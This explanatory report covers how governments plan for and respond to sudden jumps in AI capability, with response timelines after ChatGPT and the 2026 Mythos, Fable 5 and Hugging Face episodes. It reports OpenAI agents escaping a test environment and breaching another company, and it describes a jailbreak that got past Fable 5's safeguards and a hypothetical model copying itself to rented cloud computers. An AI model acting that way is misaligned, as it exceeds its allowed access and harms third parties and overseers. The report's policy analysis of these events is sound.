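# Government contingency planning for sudden leaps in AI capability

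## What is a sudden leap in AI capability, and why would a government need a plan for it?

Government contingency planning for sudden leaps in AI capability means deciding in advance how a state would respond if AI systems became much more capable within a short time. A contingency plan sets out who does what, and under which authority, if a given event occurs. Governments write such plans for floods, epidemics, bank failures and cyber attacks, but AI is a newer subject for them. A few companies train the frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and these models can gain new abilities abruptly. Some of these abilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, matter to national security as soon as anyone has them.

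A capability jump, as used here, is a rise in what AI systems can do that is large and fast enough to make existing government plans or defences inadequate. Whether a gain qualifies depends on how prepared the government is, so a modest gain in the ability to break into hospital networks may count as a jump even if a large gain in mathematics does not. A jump can come from a break in the measured trend, from steady progress that crosses a dangerous threshold, or from progress that officials had not noticed.

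### Breaks in the trend

The clearest break so far came in September 2024 with the first "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on it has risen by 14 points a year since then, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight candidate curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fitting. On three measures, two separate straight lines did best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. On the fourth, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a single straight line did best.

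The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, some months before the first reasoning model came out. Officials watching at the time would have had trouble telling that progress was speeding up.

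Since then the general index has climbed steadily. Epoch AI's score of 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 implies a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5, thirteen months earlier. Narrower measures have been less steady. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, measures the length of cyber tasks by the hours a human expert would need, and estimates the length that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months; by February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months. Two models from spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded both trends, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The institute leaves open whether they are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. It also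 cannot say how large the break was, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours.

A less precise sign of a break from the trend is how much a model can work out without writing down its reasoning, which matters because people can inspect written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that Astra can complete tasks of roughly 15 to 40 minutes this way. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Astra solved nearly everything in their test suite, so the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

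### Thresholds crossed at a steady pace

Smooth progress can also take a government by surprise. In the statistical model behind one of Epoch AI's measures, an AI model's chance of answering a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. With a set to 1, a model whose ability is three units below the difficulty succeeds about 5% of the time, and one three units above succeeds about 95% of the time. If ability rises at a constant rate, scores on a test whose questions are all about equally hard will stay near zero for a long time, then climb quickly to near 100%.

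Something like this may explain the jump in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 62.7%, for GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. The general index kept to its usual pace over those months. Whether GPT-5.5 looks like a leap also depends on the measure. It is one of the two models that broke UK AISI's cyber trends, but it scores about two points above GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5.4 came out seven weeks earlier, so the gain is almost exactly what a rate of 14 points a year would predict.

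For a government, an AI model crossing a capability threshold matters more than the rate of progress that led to it. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* (2026) quotes UK AISI as saying that two years earlier the best models "could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks". Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Defences that were adequate against the earlier models may fail against one that can complete such an attack, whether progress between them was gradual or sudden.

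### Progress that officials had not noticed

Companies use new AI models internally before releasing them, and sometimes never release them. This is called internal deployment, and people outside the company may not know what such a model can do. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company could automate much of its AI research without outsiders seeing it.

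AI capability can jump without a new model, so an official who waits for a product launch can miss the change. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, UK AISI received a later checkpoint, a newer saved version of the same model. This version completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

Testing methods can also hide progress. UK AISI lets a model process at most 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) on each of its shorter cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over the years. It allows up to 100 million in its network simulations, and finds that performance would probably still improve beyond that. Public trackers also lag behind model releases. METR, a research non-profit, publishes similar estimates for software work on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warns that a measurement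 may come some time after a model's release, or never.

### The steps of a response

Suppose that an unreleased frontier model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use this case to argue that a government can plan without forecasting. It need only imagine the event happening today and ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for it, whom that agency should consult, and what legal powers it would need to stop the model. A full response has five steps: detect, assess, decide, act and stand down.

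To detect a leap, a government needs a source of information, such as a duty on companies to report, an agreement that lets officials test models early, or an intelligence service with its own sources. UK AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, had tested more than 30 frontier systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), inside the US Commerce Department. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, can share what it learns about other states. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

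To assess a claim, a government needs experts who can judge it within days and tests that the newest model does not pass outright. To decide what to do, it needs a named person with the authority to make the decision. A trigger, which is a condition agreed in advance that starts a given action when met, also speeds up the decision, because disagreements about where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can delay officials for weeks. To act, the government needs legal powers and organizations that can carry out the action, such as a cloud provider able to switch machines off, a software company able to issue a fix, or a hospital with staff to install it. To stand down, it needs conditions for ending the restrictions and a date on which any emergency power lapses, since a temporary measure with neither can easily become permanent.

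A pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that governments could improvise few of the capabilities they might need. The team listed 65 such capabilities and rated 13 of them against scenarios of loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-enabled biological and cyber attack. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could not use the capability in time unless it had prepared. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any, so a single gap could undo the response. Cyber and biological cases looked better because existing institutions could do part of the work. At most two of the researchers rated each capability, and the team presents the results as an illustration of the method.

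### What delay costs

If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t months. UK AISI calculates that d has been 4.2 months since late 2024 on METR's software tasks, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The table applies that figure, and UK AISI's own two estimates for cyber tasks, to responses of three lengths.

| Doubling time | Growth in three weeks | Growth in eight weeks | Growth in eleven months |
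|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (cyber, estimate of November 2025) | 1.06 times | 1.17 times | 2.6 times |
| 4.7 months (cyber, estimate of February 2026) | 1.11 times | 1.31 times | 5.1 times |
| 4 months (software, with Mythos Preview) | 1.13 times | 1.38 times | 6.7 times |

If the length of task that AI models can manage doubles every four months, a government that starts responding when models can manage ten-hour tasks will face models that can manage 11-hour tasks after three weeks, 14-hour tasks after eight weeks and 67-hour tasks after eleven months. A government that takes most of a year to respond will therefore be responding to models that have long been overtaken. The difference between three weeks and eight is small, so smooth growth alone gives no reason to respond in three weeks rather than eight.

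The formula leaves out the reasons to respond quickly. A break in the trend arrives at full size on the first day, so every day of delay is a day of full exposure. That exposure begins when the developer has the model, which may be well before any official hears of it. The capability also spreads through open-weight models, which anyone can download and run and nobody can recall afterwards. In 2026, UK AISI found that one such model trailed the frontier in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If the lead is four months, an eight-week response uses up nearly half of it, and an eleven-month response ends after open-weight models have caught up.

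The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays constant and that the response does not slow progress. UK AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, and its data include only six tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated time horizons for only 14 models. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, interprets METR's figures as tenfold growth a year, which is faster than any row of the table, but its author expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

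Task length is only a proxy for danger. It measures how long a task a model can complete, but models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and complete others that take people days. UK AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker starts inside the network. Task length also doesn't account for who has access to the model, what safeguards the developer has added, or whether the likely targets have patched their software. A doubling of task length might not change the danger, or it might enable an attack that nobody could carry out before.

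### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that AI will transform society suddenly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI methods may improve suddenly but argue that the economic effects depend on the slower stages of building products and getting them adopted. Electricity took nearly forty years after the first central power station to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If AI follows this pattern, governments have time for ordinary legislation and should build resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it.

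Emergency measures also have drawbacks, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). Such measures restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden the companies that make a tool more than the criminals who misuse it, and bypass normal lawmaking. With open-weight models so close behind, limits on access work for a few months at most. To keep access limited for longer, a government would have to license models and restrict open ones, and its powers would keep growing. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws at a scale no human could match, and that free access to those tools ended up helping defenders.

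The argument from slow adoption is strong for jobs and growth but, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, much weaker for deliberate harm, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to change how they work. One capable user is enough to cause harm, and an unreleased model may cause it without any outside user. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, which Chan and colleagues cite, OpenAI's own agents got out of a test environment and broke into another company. Resilience remains the better protection wherever a defence exists and people have had time to install it, but a sudden leap in capability shortens that time.

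The two sides agree more about monitoring AI than about intervening. *AI as Normal Technology* lists sudden rises in offensive capability among the shocks that resilience must address, and considers early-warning systems useful however AI develops. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025), which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with contributors to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, says that governments need the expertise to track AI and should watch for rapid gains made in secret. The two sides still disagree about how far a government should restrict companies once it finds something, though Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing before release, done well, could give defenders more time. Defenders can use that time only if someone has already decided which systems to repair first and who will do the work.

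## How fast did governments respond to ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a "research preview" to collect user feedback. The company later told an Italian court that it had not expected the product to become so popular, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). The table shows the number of days from the release to each of the main government responses.

| Date | Day | Response | Kind |
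|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2023 | 103 | UK announces an expert taskforce | New body |
| 31 March 2023 | 121 | Italy announces an order against ChatGPT, signed the day before | Binding order under an existing law |
| 11 April 2023 | 132 | China publishes draft rules on generative AI | Draft of binding rules |
| 24 April 2023 | 145 | UK gives its taskforce £100 million | New body |
| 4 May 2023 | 155 | White House meets four chief executives | Statement |
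| 21 July 2023 | 233 | Seven US companies make safety commitments | Voluntary promises |
| 15 August 2023 | 258 | China's rules take effect | Binding rules |
| 30 October 2023 | 334 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | Binding rules, mainly for federal agencies |
| 1 November 2023 | 336 | AI Safety Summit opens at Bletchley Park, UK | Statement and new bodies |
| 1 August 2024 | 610 | EU AI Act enters into force | Binding rules |
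| 2 August 2025 | 976 | The Act's duties for general-purpose models start to apply | Binding rules |

Within a single government, more demanding responses took longer. After ChatGPT's release, the White House took 155 days to meet with AI companies' chief executives, 233 to obtain promises from companies and 334 to issue an order with legal force. China took 132 days to produce draft rules and another 126 to put final rules into effect. The pattern is weaker across governments. Italy issued a binding order before most governments had done anything. Britain announced a new body seven weeks before the White House meeting, but still had no binding rules for frontier models when the EU's AI Act entered into force.

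### Why Italy was fast

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Press reports of the breach led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an inquiry (Chiara, 2025). On 30 March, the Garante's president signed an order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order came 120 days after ChatGPT's release, but 10 days after the breach that prompted it.

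The president could act so quickly because he already had the power. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) cites the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets a national authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data, and the Garante's internal regulations, which let its president act alone in urgent cases. The full panel then has to confirm the measure within a month or it lapses (Il Foglio, 2023). The panel confirmed this one on 8 April.

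OpenAI blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate. Its managers met the panel by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante set out nine demands. The Garante would suspend the order if OpenAI met the first seven, which included a privacy notice, a way to object to the use of one's data in training, and a question about the user's age. ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the president signed the order.

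However, the Garante had power only over personal data. *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) lists its objections: OpenAI did not tell people it was collecting their data, had no apparent legal basis for training on it, produced inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. None of these concerned how capable the model was. The Garante would have had no grounds to act against a model that could break into hospital networks but handled personal data correctly.

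The order also had legal weaknesses. In an online discussion with Benedetto (2023), Carlo Blengino objected that the president had given no reasons for the extraordinary urgency that allowed him to bypass the panel. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, but the Tribunale di Roma annulled the fine in March 2026. By the time of the fine, OpenAI had an Irish subsidiary, which made the Irish regulator the lead authority for the whole EU. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

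The ruling does not change the 2023 order, but it shows that Italy's speed depended partly on circumstance. In March 2023 no European regulator had yet recognised an OpenAI establishment in the EU, so each national authority could act within its own territory. If a company has a European headquarters, a national authority normally has to work through the lead regulator. The Garante later had a similar chance to act directly against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On 30 January 2025, ten days after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, it restricted DeepSeek's use of Italians' data. According to the Garante (2026), the app had by then reached millions of downloads within days.

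### Why new rules took longer

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also built on existing rules. Its draft *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), would have required providers to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before launch, both under older regulations. Providers would also have had to label images and videos under the regulator's rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for AI-generated media. The regulator had issued those rules in the same month that ChatGPT came out.

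The draft was severe in places. It required generated content to be "true and accurate", gave providers three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content, and applied to research as well as to public services. The regulator spent some of the 126 days between the draft and the rules making the requirements workable. After a public consultation, it exempted research that does not reach the public and dropped the three-month deadline.

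The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring or policing. A model that can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus has no single intended use, so it fitted this scheme badly. The member states agreed their position on the Act on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release. Their position mentioned general-purpose AI but left the details to a later decision.

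The European Parliament had not yet settled its position on the AI Act when ChatGPT was released, so it could still add duties for developers of large models, which it did in June 2023. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. Negotiators settled the dispute in December, 374 days after ChatGPT's release, with basic duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for the most powerful.

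The EU would have taken even longer if it had not already been negotiating the AI Act when ChatGPT was released. The Act took almost 1,200 days to go from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, a law proposed on the day of ChatGPT's release would have entered into force in March 2026. The 610 days in the table also overstate how quickly the EU responded, because developers of general-purpose models had no duties under the Act until day 976.

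### Promises and new bodies

The White House began by asking AI companies to act voluntarily. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, the companies named in Hunton's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. According to the White House (2023), officials asked them to follow the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the AI Risk Management Framework, two existing documents that do not bind companies.

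In July the four companies (Alphabet through Google), joined by Amazon, Inflection and Meta, promised to test the security of their models before release and to share information about risks. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies to Manage* (2023) lists these and their other commitments. Eight more companies signed in September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) calls the commitments "an important bridge to government action" and announces a forthcoming executive order. Seven weeks later, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies many tasks and required developers of the largest models to report to the government. The United States had binding rules nine months before the EU because a president can issue such an order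 without a vote in Congress.

The British government set up its Foundation Model Taskforce and later changed its purpose. It modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Covid-19 vaccines, and had it report directly to the prime minister. But the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* is mostly about growth, with money for computing infrastructure and for using AI in public services. The statement promises safe and reliable models but does not mention any danger that the taskforce should watch for.

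The entrepreneur Ian Hogarth became the taskforce's chair in June, 97 days after the first announcement, and linked the job to a coming summit on AI safety. On 7 September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, as a minister told the UK Parliament. By then, the summit's aims included collaboration on evaluating what models can do. At Bletchley Park in November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, the same month.

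### How much did ChatGPT change government attention?

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an event that suddenly draws public and official attention to a problem. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the idea to ChatGPT's launch. Until then, public debate about AI had been abstract. OpenAI let anyone try the chatbot for free, and millions did so within days and shared the results. Microsoft then built it into widely used products, which made it look respectable.

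It is harder to show how far this attention reached governments. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) compares Swedish debate before and after the launch, using hand-classified opinion articles in leading newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary finding is that academics, rather than politicians, were leading the debate. Opinion articles are an indirect measure of government attention, since a ministry can draft a law without publishing any.

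Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments and used a language model to classify those about AI and work. Attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026, though speeches about AI and work still made up less than 1% of the total in 2026. Of the responses speakers proposed to AI's effects on work, 55% were to promote and invest in AI and 22% were to regulate or restrict it, which resembles the British taskforce's first set of aims. The data start after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show what the release changed.

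*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of AI in the US Congress and the UK Parliament from 2011 and found that they were still rising in 2020, although they fell in Canada that year. Some of the growth after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would therefore probably have happened anyway. To isolate ChatGPT's effect, a study would need a series that covers the years before and after the release, and ideally a comparison with another technology that had no similar release.

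### Was the slowness reasonable?

The public attention ChatGPT drew was more of a surprise than its capability. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model of the same family, in 2020, and developers had been paying to use it for two years. In November 2022, ChatGPT let anyone talk to such a model in a browser. The larger advance in capability came with GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (day 104), and nearly every response in the table came after it. The White House meeting, for example, took place 155 days after ChatGPT's release but only 51 days after GPT-4's. Some of the responses may have been reactions to GPT-4, which would make them faster than the count from ChatGPT suggests.

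ChatGPT posed no acute danger. It gave wrong answers, helped students cheat and leaked some conversation titles, but none of this required governments to act within days. Waiting also gave China's regulator time to correct its draft and the EU time to write rules for models it had not foreseen in its original proposal. Because governments were under little pressure to hurry, their response times probably overstate how long they would need in an emergency.

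Some of the delays would be hard to shorten even then. A government that has no legal power over a model must pass a law or find an existing one that fits, and a new advisory body needs a chair and staff before it can start work. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it would grow by about 6% in the ten days between the ChatGPT data breach and the Italian order, and about 32-fold in the 610 days between ChatGPT's release and the AI Act's entry into force.

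### Which measures lasted

Executive Order 14110 was the quickest of the broad binding measures in the West and the easiest to undo. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, 448 days after it was issued. The companies' voluntary promises were never legally binding. The US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced in the week of the Bletchley summit, was meant to help carry out the order but continued after it was revoked. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused its mission more on national security and competitiveness.

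In Europe the AI Act is still in place, but the data protection cases against ChatGPT have achieved little. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) finds that European authorities had made only one final decision about the launch period, an Italian fine that was later annulled. It also finds that pressure without fines worked better. OpenAI changed its product within weeks of the Italian order, and in 2024 the Irish regulator persuaded Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts by almost a year.

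China's rules still apply, and the British taskforce is now UK AISI, a name it took in February 2025. The taskforce was set up both to build up Britain's own AI and to make models safe, but it now works only on safety.

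## How fast did governments act on the AI surprises of 2026?

Governments could safely take months to respond to ChatGPT, but the surprises of 2026 involved AI breaking into computer systems, where delay could do real damage. Between April and July, the US government had to deal with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, its successors Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. It took 56 days to issue a binding order in the first case and three days in the second. In the third, it had settled for a voluntary agreement by the end of September.

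### Mythos Preview: a meeting in a day, an order in eight weeks

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into a working attack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

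On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of the largest banks at the Treasury to warn them, though the meeting did not oblige anyone to act. It helped that many of the bankers happened to be in Washington already for an industry meeting, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Officials also had a head start because Anthropic had been coordinating with national security agencies. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, reports that Bessent and Vice President JD Vance had also questioned the heads of AI and technology companies about model security before the announcement.

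President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, 56 days after the announcement. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office with a few dozen staff, reportedly led much of the drafting. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary arrangement with developers. David Sacks, a former chief AI adviser to Trump who was still influential, reportedly delayed an earlier version.

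Politico published a leaked draft on 22 May, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable differences. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer passed it to other trusted partners, while the signed order allows 30. Some industry officials wanted 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. There was no public sign of a text for most of the eight weeks. The draft existed by day 45, so the dispute over it can explain only the last 11 days, unless Sacks had also held up earlier versions.

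The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian federal systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators to check reported software flaws and decide which to repair first. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a classified test of cyber ability, set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and agree a voluntary framework for developers to show such models to the government before release.

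The order therefore bound federal agencies but not developers. Trump included a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing one. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy listed open questions, including how agencies would define the threshold, who would take part in the clearinghouse and how companies would qualify as trusted partners. CISA had to carry out its tasks after losing about a third of its staff in a year, according to Horizon.

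Three days after the order, Trump signed a companion memorandum, NSPM-11, which is mostly about adopting AI faster in defence and intelligence. It gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing so that they could take on the newest models from several suppliers, and to begin setting up a reserve of outside experts. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI incident response", but the public text never uses the term again and assigns the job to nobody. The definition covers AI systems that malfunction, lose data or come under attack, so it would not cover a model that works perfectly but has become dangerous. A classified annex, due within 90 days, may go further.

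Other governments had fewer options because the model belonged to an American company. Britain could measure the danger itself through UK AISI's tests, but many foreign governments and businesses could only ask for access to check their own software. Anthropic gave US officials a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such links. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The episode still damaged trust, and the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Anthropic's next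 launch.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: offline three days after launch

That launch came on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few Glasswing partners. The government had warning of this too. US officials and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the date several times and that nobody objected.

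Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, raised the alarm. Its researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards, and reported it to Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. They referred him to Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

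Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An administration official told Axios officials had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. On either account Anthropic had less than a day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

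Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting the models to any destination or to any "foreign person" wherever located, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone. That evening, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the goal was to take the models offline, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the licence requirement the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

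### What the government knew, and what Anthropic disputed

It is still unclear how much evidence officials had when they acted. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but his letter contained no technical findings. A US official later told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it realised the problem needed attention, which does not establish whether the tests came before or after the letter.

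Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). Four House members, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluation and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026).

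Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws found this way were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. After two weeks of further testing, Anthropic reported that three models less capable than Fable 5 had found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the one working demonstration of an attack in Amazon's report.

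Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but some outsiders agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration. Officials replied that the jailbreak did unlock dangerous abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

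Anthropic did make concessions. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, mentions the demonstration of an attack, which its first statement did not mention. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more programming requests that are harmless than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power and staff for joint research.

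### Eighteen days to lift the controls

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On Wednesday Trump and Amodei sat in the same room at the G7 summit in France, where allies that had just lost access called for global cooperation on safety standards. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, two weeks after the first letter. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

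Part of the delay came from disagreement over what would count as a repair. An official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and asked for more. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts may be true, since safeguards can be strong in general and still have one weakness, but nobody had decided beforehand how small a weakness would be acceptable.

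Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Ending the controls also settled little for other companies. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 26 June another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 was under government review at the time, said such reviews were not sustainable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the arrangement as an ad hoc regulatory regime.

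### The Hugging Face breach: eleven weeks to a voluntary accord

In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had deployed the model behind the attack only internally, so the government had no release to stop.

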